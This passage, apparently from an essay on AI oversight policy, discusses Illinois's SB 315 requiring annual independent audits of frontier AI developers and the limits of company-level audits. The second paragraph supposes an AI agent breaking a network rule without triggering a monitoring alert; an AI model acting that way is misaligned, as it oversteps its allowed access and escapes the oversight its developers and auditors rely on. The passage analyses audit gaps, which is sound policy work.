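Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty addresses part of Gyges's criticism, because a developer can't avoid a required audit by withdrawing an invitation.

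But an annual audit of a company does not cover every run. If a developer commits to monitoring its agents and investigating serious alerts, an auditor can confirm that it did both even if an agent broke the network rule that year without triggering an alert. To settle the September claim, the auditor would have to examine that claim specifically, and the firewall log from September would still have to exist at the time of the audit.
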